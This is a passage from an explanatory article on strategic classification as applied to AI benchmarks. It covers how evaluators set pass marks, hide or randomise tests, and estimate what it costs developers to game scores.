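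If the models' qualities are spread evenly between 50 and 100, only 4% of them lie between the real mark and the imagined one, but the agency misjudges 20% of them. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the parties whose result changes. This set can be much larger than the original disagreement because gaming moves many parties to where the two rules differ.

The table shows what happens when developers guess too low or too high. It also includes an agency that made no allowance for gaming and set the mark at 70.

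| What developers believe | Wrong decisions if the real mark is 80 | Wrong decisions if the real mark is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is 2 points lower than it is | 20% | 0% |
| The mark is where it is | 0% | 20% |
| The mark is 2 points higher than it is | 4% | 16% |

With a mark of 80, the price of opacity is positive in both cases. With a mark of 70, it is negative, because secrecy stops some or all of the bad models from passing. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price was negative, but in their experiments on artificial data and a large set of loan requests, it could be large and positive. Secrecy particularly harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. A small AI laboratory that knows few other developers could be in a similar position.

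A designer can reveal only part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies designers who give everyone the same partial information, such as that the real rule is one of several. A designer can also publish a random rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that this can give more accurate decisions than any fixed rule, because it reduces what a party gains from a small change in its score. Randomness has no such advantage if nobody games the rule.

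The agency could announce that it will draw the pass mark at random between 64 and 76 after developers submit their models. Each extra point would then raise the chance of passing by one twelfth, which is worth 2/12 = 0.17 to the developer. Gaining that point costs 0.2, so no developer would game the test. The agency would make the wrong decision about 6% of models, compared with 20% at a fixed mark of 70. A fixed mark of 80 would be more accurate still, but developers would game it.

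Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because a designer can always give the fixed one a probability of 100%. They also prove that the random rule is strictly more accurate if even the best fixed rule makes some mistakes and there are at least two equally good fixed rules that parties can't game with the same response.

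For example, suppose an agency can use either of two tests. Passing is worth 2 to a developer, and gaming either test costs 1.5. If the agency announces which test it will use, a developer with a bad model gains 0.5 by gaming it. If the agency instead tosses a coin after the model has arrived, the developer has no reason to game either test, because gaming one costs 1.5 for a 50% chance of passing, which is worth 1, and gaming both costs 3 for a pass worth 2. But if one kind of practice raised both scores, the coin toss wouldn't help. A random rule can also pass one model and fail another that is just as good, which may be hard to defend when a contract is at stake.

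Hiding the rule can cause further trouble when the designer keeps revising it. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that parties know only the earlier rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by either 1/(1 − γ) or the number of starting points from which a party could reach the same apparent features, depending on the situation.

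If γ is 0.9, 1/(1 − γ) is 10. Developers with long memories keep responding to a rule after the designer has dropped it, and at this value of γ a new rule takes seven rounds to count for more than all the old ones combined. The result covers only rules without randomness. It also assumes that some rule would classify everybody correctly and that the designer learns the truth after each decision, which few benchmark designers do.

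The results on pass marks are compatible with those of Truong and colleagues because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A developer who doesn't know which tasks will come up has a reason to build a broadly capable model, while one who is unsure of the pass mark may only misjudge how many points to add. A designer can therefore hide the questions and still publish the pass mark.

### How submissions reveal a hidden test

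A developer can learn about a hidden test from the scores it receives. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the developer gets an exact score for each list of answers it submits. By changing one answer at a time, the developer can work out the complete answer key in about 1,000 submissions.

Far fewer submissions are enough to raise the score. Suppose the developer submits 100 lists of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below by chance. The developer reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 lists on each question. The combined list would score about 60%. With 400 lists, it would score about 69%, even though the developer has never looked at a question. On new questions, the developer would still score about 50%.

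Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 to limit this. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the step is 3 points, changing one answer in 1,000 has no visible effect. A list of random answers has about a 3% chance of beating 50% by that much. After one does, the next has to reach 56%, which almost never happens by luck. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, even if developers base each one on all the earlier results.

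The disadvantage is that the leaderboard also hides real improvements smaller than the step. A developer with several accounts could get around the rule, so the designer has to know who is behind each submission. Less detailed feedback would also make it harder for developers to pick out a lucky variant, as they could in private testing on Chatbot Arena. However, Truong and colleagues point out that methods like the Ladder protect a fixed set of questions. These methods don't stop a developer from learning which types of task the designer favours and training for those.

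### Private and regularly replaced tests in practice

How well a designer can keep questions private depends largely on where the model runs. If the developer hands over the model, the designer can test it on its own computers, and the questions never leave them. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the designer has to send the questions there, which makes the test semi-private at best. The public can't see the questions, but the developer could save them during the first test and pay experts to answer them before the second.

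| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | Everyone | Developers can train on the answers |
| Private test on the designer's computers | The designer and anyone to whom it gives access | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Semi-private test on developers' servers | The designer and each developer it has tested | Developers may keep the questions |
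| Regularly replaced test | Few people before the first use, possibly many afterwards | The types of task may stay the same |

A designer can look for leaks by comparing a model's score on the semi-private questions with its score on a matching set that has never left the designer's computers. The model must run on those computers at least once, and both sets need a lot of questions. With 100 questions in each set and a model that gets 70% right, chance alone produces a difference with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so only a gap of about 13 points would be good evidence of a leak. With 400 questions in each set, a gap of 6.5 points would be enough.

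Who can see the questions also depends on who pays for them and who writes them. Truong and colleagues mention OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath as a sign that developers know a great deal about new abilities and how to measure them, which their theory requires. But the theory also requires the developer to be unsure what the designer will ask. A developer who can see the questions knows what to prepare for, while its rivals have to prepare for everything, so the random test gives it an advantage it wouldn't have if everyone could see the questions. A designer who accepts money from a developer should disclose this from the start and set aside some questions that the developer never sees.

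Other benchmarks rely on replacing their questions. LiveBench updates its tasks every month with material from recent sources, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its visitors, but Truong and colleagues note that its results reflect the preferences of the people who happen to use it.

Monthly updates protect against contamination, but they don't by themselves prevent training on the test task. To prevent that, designers need to add new types of task, which takes longer. HELM has added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere have produced hundreds every year. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the largest losses came from revealing many tasks and rarely adding new ones, which they say many current benchmarks do.

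## What goes wrong when the designer misjudges the cost of gaming?

A designer who overestimates the cost of gaming passes bad models, and one who underestimates it rejects good ones. In the earlier example, an agency published a pass mark of 80 to enforce a true standard of 70, because passing was worth 2 to a developer and each point of gaming cost 0.2. The table shows what happens at that mark if the real cost is different, assuming the models' true quality is spread evenly between 50 and 100.

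| Real cost per point | Points a developer can afford | Lowest true quality that passes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 60 | 20% (bad models pass) |
| 0.2 | 10 | 70 | None |
| 0.4 | 5 | 75 | 10% (good models fail) |
| Too high for anyone to game | 0 | 80 | 20% (good models fail) |

If gaming is harder than expected, the agency can wrongly reject only models within the 10 points it added to the standard. If gaming is easier, the damage has no such limit. At a real cost of 0.05, developers can raise their scores by 40 points, and every model passes.

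A bad estimate of the cost can also lead to more errors than ignoring gaming. At a real cost of 0.4, an agency that ignored gaming and published 70 would wrongly pass the models between 65 and 70, also 10% of the total. At any higher cost, ignoring gaming would be more accurate than publishing 80. Misjudging the value of passing has the same effect as misjudging the cost, since the right mark depends only on the ratio of the two.

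### One mark for unequal developers

No single mark is right for developers with different gaming costs, even if the agency knows every developer's cost. Suppose half are large companies, for which gaming costs 0.1 per point, and half are small laboratories, for which it costs 0.4. The right mark would be 90 for the companies and 75 for the laboratories.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that the agency's mistakes always favour the group with the lower cost of gaming. Their main example is the SAT, an American college admissions test for which richer families can buy coaching. In the agency's case, a pass mark below 75 would pass more bad models than 75 does without rescuing any good ones, and a mark above 90 would only fail more good models. The agency should therefore choose a mark from 75 to 90, and anywhere in that range it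 wrongly accepts only companies' models and wrongly rejects only laboratories' models.

Moving the mark within this range shifts the mistakes from one group to the other. At a mark of m, the companies' models that wrongly pass span 90 − m points, and the laboratories' models that wrongly fail span m − 75 points. These add up to 15 points, so the agency misjudges 15% of all models whichever mark it chooses. Hu and colleagues show that this holds when costs are linear and proportional, scores are evenly spread, the groups are equally large and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

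The choice does matter if points near the top of the scale cost more. Suppose every point above 80 costs each developer twice as much as before. The right marks are then 85 for the companies and 75 for the laboratories. A mark of 75 misclassifies companies' models in a 15-point band, while a mark of 85 misclassifies laboratories' models in a 12.5-point band. An agency that wants the fewest mistakes will choose 85, and all of those mistakes will affect the small laboratories. Hu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the cost rises more and more steeply, and that the opposite happens when it flattens out. The steep case seems more realistic, because the last few points on a benchmark are usually the hardest to gain.

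Helping the disadvantaged group to pay for gaming can backfire. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, scores run from 0 to 1, and the true standard is 0.4 for the advantaged group and 0.3 for the disadvantaged one. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker's best pass mark is 0.398, which judges the disadvantaged group perfectly but wrongly admits advantaged candidates between 0.272 and 0.4. If the decision-maker can offer a subsidy, it does best by paying 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raising the pass mark to 0.546. Disadvantaged candidates between 0.3 and 0.348 then fail, candidates in both groups who have to game the test to pass spend more than before, and no candidate gains. The higher pass mark causes this result, so an organiser who gave small laboratories free computing time for tuning could avoid it by leaving the pass mark unchanged.

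### Committing to a rule once

Some designers have only one chance to choose a rule, or can't afford even one bad round. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study this situation for rules that compare a weighted sum of several features with a pass mark. In their model, changing the features from x to x′ costs

c(x, x′) = φ(‖Σ^(1/2)·(x′ − x)‖)

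Σ is a cost matrix like the one Björkegren and colleagues use, which describes how hard the features are to change. The double bars stand for a measure of length, such as straight-line distance, and φ is a function that never falls as the distance grows. Let u* be the longest distance, measured in this way, that a party can afford. If β is the list of weights in the rule, the most that a party can add to its weighted sum is

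u*·‖β‖_*

The second factor is the dual norm of the weights. For straight-line distance, it equals √(βᵀΣ⁻¹β), which is large when the rule puts a lot of weight on features that are easy to change. With a single task, a cost of 0.2 per point and u* = 2, the formula gives 2/0.2 = 10 points, as in the agency's example.

Now suppose the score is the average of two tasks, where a point costs 0.2 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2, and neither affects the other. A developer can then raise the average by

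2·√(0.5²/0.2² + 0.5²/0.1²) = 11.2 points

If the true cost of gaming task 1 is half what the designer assumed, this reach grows to 14.1 points. The same error on task 2 raises it to 20.6. A designer with little time should study the task that is easiest to game, because a mistake there does the most damage.

A designer who knows the reach can add it to the mark and get the same accuracy as if nobody gamed the test. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a designer who has the cost even slightly wrong has no such guarantee. For any two different cost matrices and any share ε between 0 and ½, they construct a population in which a perfect rule exists for each cost, but

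- every rule that is perfect under the first cost misjudges a share ε of the population under the second, and
- every rule that is perfect under the second cost misjudges a share 1 − ε under the first.

The last clause of the printed theorem refers to the second cost, but the proof shows that it should refer to the first. As printed, the same rule would be both perfect and mostly wrong under the second cost.

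The idea behind the proof also works with a single score. Suppose half of all models have a quality of 71 and are good enough, and the other half have a quality of 69 and aren't. If developers can afford to add 10 points by gaming the test, a pass mark of 80 sorts the models perfectly, because the good ones can reach 81 and the bad ones only 79. If developers can afford to add only 5 points, a pass mark of 75 likewise sorts them perfectly. But if the agency publishes 80 and developers can afford only 5 points, every good model fails. If it publishes 75 and they can afford 10, every bad model passes. Either way, the agency misjudges half the models, which is no better than tossing a coin. If only a tenth of the models were good, it would misjudge 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

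This is a worst case, because Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld choose the population to suit the designer's mistake. The smaller the mistake, the more tightly the models must cluster around the standard. If the agency believes that a point costs 0.2 and it really costs 0.198, its estimate of the reach is off by a tenth of a point. That error would ruin the test only if every model lay within about a twentieth of a point of 70. If the models are evenly spread, it affects only 0.2% of them. But some clustering is realistic, because an agency may well set its standard near the level of current models, and the leading models on Chatbot Arena have moved closer together.

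### The same mistake in a more ordinary population

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a population in which the good and the bad parties are equally common and each group's features follow a normal distribution. Let m be half the distance between the two groups' average scores, s the standard deviation within each group, and e the designer's error about the reach. Compared with a designer who knows the cost, the share of wrong decisions rises by

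Φ(m/s) − ½·[Φ((m − e)/s) + Φ((m + e)/s)]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose good models score 75 on average before any gaming and bad ones 65, so m is 5. The table compares a test on which the two groups overlap a good deal (s = 5) with one that separates them almost perfectly (s = 1).

| Error about the reach, in points | Extra wrong decisions if s = 5 | Extra wrong decisions if s = 1 |
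|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 17.3% | 48.9% |

Small errors in estimating the cost of gaming do little harm. On the overlapping test, which misclassifies 16% of models even when the designer knows the cost, a pass mark set slightly too high rejects some additional good models but also nearly as many additional bad ones. Small errors do even less harm on the well-separated test, but it fails badly once the error exceeds half the distance between the groups.

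Large errors become more likely as the number of features grows. In the cases that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot, the extra error climbs towards 50% as they add features, because a small mistake about the features that are easiest to change has a large effect on the reach. A composite benchmark with dozens of tasks could have the same problem if developers can game a few of them very easily.

### Planning for a range of costs

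An agency that is unsure how hard a test is to game might assume the lowest plausible difficulty and set a high passing mark to be safe. If gaming is harder than assumed, the agency will reject good models.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend that the designer write down all the costs that seem possible, which they call the uncertainty set, and choose the rule whose error is smallest under the worst cost in the set. In symbols, the designer solves

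min over rules β of [max over costs c in C of the error of β under c]

where C is the uncertainty set. Suppose the agency believes that a point costs between 0.1 and 0.4, and the models are evenly spread again.

| Published mark | Wrong decisions if a point costs 0.1 | If it costs 0.2 | If it costs 0.4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 80 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
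| 82.5 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 90 | 0% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The best choice by this criterion is 82.5. It is 12.5 points above the true standard, halfway between the 5 points that developers can add if gaming costs the most and the 20 they can add if it costs the least. But if a point really costs 0.2, this choice makes the agency misjudge 5% of models instead of none. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe their focus as entirely theoretical and ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't measure how much accuracy the method would lose on real data.

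With several features, a computer has to search for the rule. Counting mistakes directly makes the search intractable, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld minimise a stand-in that is never smaller than the error rate:

max{0, 1 − y·(β·x + u*·‖β‖_*)}

Here y is +1 for a qualified party and −1 for an unqualified one, and the pass mark is part of β·x. An added penalty, proportional to u*·‖β‖_*, discourages rules that let parties easily change their scores. If the penalty is large enough, the problem becomes convex, so a method that improves the rule step by step can't get stuck at a poor solution. At each step, the method finds the worst cost in the set for the current rule and adjusts the rule against it. Each step is quick because the cost matters only through a single number, the dual norm. The gap to the best solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as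 many steps.

The method can't help a designer who faces the population in the impossibility theorem. If half of the models are at 69, half are at 71, and developers can raise scores by up to either 5 or 10 points, every possible pass mark misclassifies half of the models in the worst case.

A very wide uncertainty set gives the designer little guidance. Suppose the agency thinks the cost of gaming could be anything from 0.05 per point to so high that nobody can game the test. At the lowest cost, every pass mark up to 90 lets all the models through, and 40% of them are bad. None of these marks does worse at any other cost, so they all share a worst case of 40%. The agency would get the same guarantee by accepting every model without a test. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore advise making the set no larger than necessary.

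Too narrow a set is also risky, because the guarantee covers only the costs inside it. If the agency publishes 82.5 and a point really costs 0.05, every model passes. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that, under suitable assumptions, performance declines gradually as the true cost moves away from the set, but they haven't proved it.

### A rough estimate that was good enough

Hardt and colleagues found much more tolerance for error in an experiment with data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users review places. They had 7,076 short reviews, half of them labelled as spam, and used the 15 most informative of 60 features. They guessed how much each change would hurt a spammer, and call the resulting values "rather arbitrary". They set a cost of 1 for removing a web link or a phone number, which defeats the purpose of the message, and 0.1 for adding words or capital letters,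 which does the spammer little harm.

Hardt and colleagues then deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs. They added random noise to the list of costs it used, which turned the list about 23 degrees away from the true one (the sine of the angle was 0.394). The true cost, which the simulated spammers responded to, also included a term based on the squared distance between the old and new features that the assumed cost left out. The algorithm still classified more reviews correctly than a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores gaming, even when spammers changed their reviews only a little. The paper shows the accuracies only in graphs.

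They also tried combining the assumed costs with the weights the standard method had learned from the data. This mixture was often more accurate than either method alone. At one extreme, it keeps the standard method's weights and only raises the threshold, much as a benchmark designer might keep the usual composite score and raise the pass mark.

The experiment doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns a population built to make the mistake as harmful as possible. It suggests that a rough estimate of the cost can be better than none when the data are less unfavorable. But a method that ignores gaming is a low bar, and a designer with a poor enough estimate won't beat even that, as the agency's example showed. The spammers were also simulated, and each responded optimally to the rule, so the experiment tests what happens when the designer is wrong about the cost, but not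 when people respond in some other way.

### When developers don't respond exactly

In the standard theory, each party either moves exactly to the pass mark or does nothing. In the agency's example, this leaves a gap in the scores just below 80 and a spike at 80. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such gaps and spikes in real data and often didn't find them. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but scores from 2003 show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump at the rounding points.

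They did find jumps in the results of New York's high school exit exams, where teachers had nudged pupils' marks just over the pass line. The jumps disappeared after the authorities reformed the grading in 2012. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the score completely, while pupils could affect it only by studying. A developer who can run a published benchmark without limit is more like the teachers, and one who faces a hidden test is more like the pupils. Exact responses are therefore a more plausible assumption for public tests than for private ones.

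The theory's predictions can also change abruptly if a few parties don't game at all. Earlier, when every developer gamed the test, any mark from 75 to 80 was stable, meaning that the agency had no reason to change it after seeing the results. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable mark exists if any fraction of the parties, however small, never games. Suppose a tenth of developers are honest and never game the test, and the agency publishes 78. Then the only models scoring between 70 and 78 are good ones from honest developers, so the agency wants to lower the mark to 70. At 70, developers with bad models tune them to the mark, so the agency wants to raise it again. If the agency keeps correcting the mark in small steps, the mark will climb to about 74.7, drop back to 70 and start over.

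Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that the standard theory tends to lead to pass marks that are too strict. They consider a broad class of behaviour in which nobody puts more effort into gaming than passing is worth, and anyone who would pass at one mark would also pass at a lower one. Under mild assumptions, the most accurate mark is highest when everyone responds exactly, as the standard theory assumes, and so is the burden on good models of meeting it.

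Jagadeesan and colleagues' alternative is a model of noisy response, in which each party reacts perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Some do too little and others too much. Suppose half of the developers aim 2 points below the published mark and half 2 points above it. A mark of 80 would misclassify 12% of models, while any mark from 70 to 78 would misclassify only 8%. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' simulations, too, the best mark was lower when there was more noise. Their model also has stable marks, even if some parties never respond.

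Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, consider systematic errors. Their model draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People in the model feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and misjudge probabilities, so that an 80% chance might feel like 60%. A rule designed for rational parties can then fail in two ways, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence and under-defence. In over-defence, people give up on gaming that would have paid off, so the rule guards against gaming that doesn't happen and rejects good candidates. In under-defence, people game more than would be rational, and the rule accepts bad candidates.

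Some of these biases have the same effect as a different gaming cost. In their default setting, Lv and colleagues count losses 2.25 times as much as gains. If a developer weighed its spending this way and had no other bias, a cost of 0.2 per point would feel like 0.45. The developer would then add at most 4.4 points, and the agency should publish 74.4 instead of 80. Under-defence is a problem for Jagadeesan and colleagues' conclusion that the standard theory errs on the strict side, because that conclusion assumes that nobody overspends, and a start-up that needs a pass to survive might.

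Lv and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, including credit, income and spam data. The standard classifier, designed for rational parties, lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated parties were biased. On the income data, it fell from 78.5% to 72.4%, while their method reached 81.5%. Across the datasets, their method beat the standard classifier by 9 to 13 points when all the parties were biased. With rational parties, the two were usually within about a point of each other, though theirs was 3 points worse on the income data.

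These results show how much a wrong assumption about behaviour can matter, but they aren't evidence that real people or companies behave this way. The researchers simulated the biased parties using the same kinds of bias that their method expects, which gives it an advantage. Companies that run many tests and discuss the results may be less prone to such biases than individuals. The method can estimate the strength of the biases from data, but this requires each party's features from both before and after gaming, and a benchmark designer usually sees only the finished model.

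## Can a designer find out what gaming costs, and what should be done if not?

A designer can measure the cost of gaming by paying people to game a rule and watching how they respond. This worked in Kenya, where researchers had more than 1,500 participants and a fixed list of behaviours. A leaderboard has only a few dozen developers, who rarely reveal what they spend and keep finding new methods. Its designer will usually know only a range of possible costs, and sometimes not even that. The less the designer knows, the more the benchmark has to rely on bans, disclosure and audits, which can work without a cost estimate.

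### Paying people to game a rule

The Kenyan experiment imitated lending apps that decide how much credit to offer based on how people use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded, among other things, when they made calls and sent texts. In some weeks the participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could see their normal habits. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for changing one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings.

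As in the earlier example of task weights, the researchers assumed that each further unit of change costs more than the last. Moving a behaviour d units away from its normal level costs ½αd², so someone who earns β for each unit stops when αd = β. The cost is therefore

α = β/d

and the researchers could observe both quantities on the right. They estimated α at 0.591 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts. At these values, a reward of one US cent per unit would lead a typical participant to make about 2 extra calls a week, or to send about 29 extra texts. People also differed from one another. Gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th.

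The researchers then built rules to guess a person's income, intelligence test score or level of phone activity. For income, a standard statistical method gave a lot of weight to outgoing texts. The researchers' method, which accounted for the estimated costs, cut that weight by almost three quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%. They offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if a rule classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the goal. The table gives the typical error across all three targets.

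| Rule | Error if the formula is secret | Error if participants can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Based on estimated gaming costs | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report that their method's public rule had only 8% more error than the standard rule kept secret. Its error was 13% higher than that of its own secret version. By either measure, knowing the costs of gaming prevented a large part of the increase in error.

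The estimates weren't precise. The researchers used the costs alone to predict a loss of at most 4%, about half the loss they then observed. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variation in income and intelligence, so even the better rule predicted these poorly.

Three features of the experiment made it possible to estimate the cost of gaming. First, the rewards were random, so the researchers could attribute a difference between rewarded and unrewarded weeks to the reward. Second, there were enough participants to average out individual habits, though too few to show reliably whether changing one behaviour made another easier to change, and the researchers set all such effects to zero. Third, they had a definite list of behaviours. The app could measure more than 1,000, but they estimated costs for a small selection and kept the rest out of their rules. Before the experiment, they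 held group discussions to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, then described these to every participant.

A benchmark designer has none of these advantages, and Björkegren and colleagues concede that their approach is probably not feasible in many settings. As a substitute, they asked 177 people, from researchers with doctorates to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The predicted costs were generally too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75. Experts may therefore be able to tell a designer which tasks are easiest to game, which helps with choosing weights. Their predictions are less useful for setting a pass mark, which depends on how large the cost actually is.

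### Learning from repeated responses

A designer who can't run an experiment can publish a rule, see how people respond and correct it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with invented data, which they chose to show how badly the usual methods can fail. The table compares a designer who starts by ignoring gaming with one who starts with an estimate of its cost that is twice the true value and leaves out interactions between behaviours.

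| Corrections so far | Squared error after ignoring gaming at first | Squared error after starting from the poor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,961 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 626 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

With the right costs, the researchers' method achieved a lowest error of 1.94. The designer who had ignored gaming reached 2.1 after 100 corrections and 1.96 after 1,000, using data from all earlier rounds. With data from only the latest round, the rule never settled and kept switching between putting too much weight on the easiest behaviour and too little. A poor estimate of the costs is thus a useful starting point, because it avoids the worst early rounds.

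Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, developed a more systematic method for a designer who knows nobody's costs. In each round, the designer publishes a rule and a new party responds to it. The designer sees the party's features, which may have been altered, makes a decision and then learns whether the party was good or bad. Only bad parties game the rule, as with spam, where honest senders don't disguise their messages. The designer shifts the rule's weights slightly in a random direction each round and records how well the rule does. Over many rounds, these results show which direction reduces errors, so the designer reaches a good rule without working out what gaming costs.

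They measure success by Stackelberg regret, which is

(total loss from the rules the designer used) − (total loss from the best single rule)

where the second total assumes that every party would have responded to that single rule. For example, suppose a designer makes four mistakes in ten rounds. If one fixed rule would have led to a single mistake after everyone had responded to it, the regret is 3. Leaving the parties' behaviour unchanged in the comparison would flatter rules that work only until somebody games them.

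If the share of parties who game the rule stays constant, Dong and colleagues guarantee that total regret grows no faster than √d·n^(3/4), where d is the number of features and n is the number of rounds. The bound on average regret per round is therefore proportional to √d/n^(1/4). Halving that bound takes 16 times as many rounds, and a rule with twice as many features needs four times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

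These numbers are far beyond any leaderboard. The large Chatbot Arena dataset covered 243 models. If each model counted as one round, halving the guaranteed average regret from its level at 243 would take almost 3,900 models. Real progress could be faster than the guarantee, but a designer would face other difficulties. The weights would change slightly with each new model, so scores would no longer be comparable, and the designer would have to find out how good every model really was. Regret also compares the designer with the best fixed rule for the whole period. If gaming gets easier every year, the rule that was best on average over the past five years may already be too lenient.

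The method also assumes that each party thinks only about the current round, but a developer who expects to return has a reason to mislead the designer. In the example of the agency with a true standard of 70, developers can afford to add 10 points, so the right pass mark is 80. If they add no more than 5 points for a few rounds, the agency may conclude that gaming costs twice as much as it does and lower the mark to 75. A model with a quality of 65 can then pass by adding the full 10 points.

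Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the designer respond more slowly. If a party's behaviour affects the rule only after D rounds, misleading the designer brings a distant reward for a sacrifice now. Let γ be how much the party values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff today, and let payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1. The most that a party would sacrifice in one round is then

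ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)

To keep ε below 0.05, the designer has to wait 6 rounds if γ is 0.5 and 51 rounds if γ is 0.9. At four rounds a year, 51 rounds take nearly 13 years. Collecting responses and using them in batches is more efficient, but it still takes about ten times as many rounds at γ = 0.9 as with short-sighted parties. For strategic classification, the designer must also know γ. Large AI companies release models year after year and presumably care a good deal about the next round, so they are the kind of party that takes longest to learn from.

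### Estimating gaming from past results

Chen and colleagues suggest a method that needs much less data. It aims to find the smallest amount of shared practice, under tune-before-test, that makes further tuning not worthwhile. The designer would check how far apart neighbouring models have finished in the past and how much fine-tuning it takes to change their order. If neighbours are usually a point apart, and 100 training steps on a suitable open model add a point, overtaking takes about 100 steps. The designer can do this without help from developers.

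However, the result is an amount of effort, so the designer still has to know what a step costs and what the higher place is worth. In their example, Chen and colleagues simply assume that a place is worth 1,000 steps. Past scores also reflect past tuning, so two models may be a point apart because one is better, or because its developer has already raised its score several points through tuning and the next 100 steps would add almost nothing. Their case study avoided this problem by comparing models from one family, which a designer can't do when the models come from rival companies.

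An experiment of this kind still gives the designer an upper limit on the cost. If the designer can raise a model's score for 0.2 per point, a developer with the same tools needn't pay more, but one with better tools may pay much less. The agency would learn that a mark below 80 is too low, but not that 80 is high enough, and the largest errors come from thinking that gaming is harder than it is. To look for cheaper methods, a designer could give several outside teams a fixed budget and reward whichever raises an open model's score the most. Björkegren and colleagues compare their group discussions to hiring friendly hackers to find security weaknesses, and the same idea should work for benchmarks.

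### Why developers' costs are hard to know

Developers seldom publish what they spend on tuning. Chen and colleagues treat the earlier tuning of any given model as unobserved, and Singh and colleagues could only estimate how many private variants Meta had tested. Costs can be hard to estimate even with good records. Haupt and colleagues knew how much of each kind of training their small models had received, but their cost estimates for single questions were still very uncertain.

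The value of a higher rank or a pass is as uncertain as the cost of gaming, and the right pass mark depends as much on that value as on the cost. The value probably also changes over time. A start-up may value first place far more in the month before it looks for investors than in the month after, though this is an inference that these studies did not measure.

Spending on tuning also overlaps with spending on real improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the type of task being tested as a legitimate part of development, so a company may buy the same practice material for its customers and for the benchmark. Suppose the material costs 1 unit and adds 5 points, or 0.2 units per point. If better service to customers repays 0.6 units, the remaining cost is 0.08 per point. A developer for whom passing is worth 2 units can then afford 25 points instead of 10. An accountant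 auditing the company's books would see the full cost of 1 unit and have to guess how to divide it. Björkegren and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because it leaves out behaviour that changes the quality that behaviour is supposed to indicate.

Costs are also likely to fall as computing, training data and automatic tuning tools get cheaper, though this too is an inference. If the cost per point starts at 0.2 and drops by 30% a year, developers can gain 14 points through tuning after one year and 20 after two. A pass mark of 80 would then admit models with a true quality of 60. Even an agency that had measured the cost perfectly would need to measure it again within months.

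Finally, developers may use methods that the designer hasn't thought of. Someone estimating the cost of success on Chatbot Arena might study the expense of training a model that visitors like, but overlook the option of testing 27 variants and releasing the one that happened to score highest. It is hard to allow for a new method in a range of costs, because its cost is unknown and may be almost nothing. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that behaviours they hadn't studied could be changed at no cost, and left them out of the rule. A benchmark designer can leave out tasks, but this doesn't stop developers from using an unforeseen method to prepare for the remaining ones.

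### Matching the tools to what the designer knows

The table shows which tools remain useful as the designer's knowledge gets worse. Each tool also works in the rows above its own.

| What the designer knows | Tools that remain usable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Costs within narrow limits | A pass mark raised by the developers' reach; weights that reflect the cost of gaming each task; the smallest sufficient amount of shared practice | The estimate goes out of date |
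| Only a range of costs | The pass mark with the smallest worst-case error; more shared practice than seems necessary; questions drawn at random from a large hidden pool | The true cost lies outside the range |
| Not even the methods | Bans, disclosure, audits and retests on independent tasks | Nobody detects the gaming |

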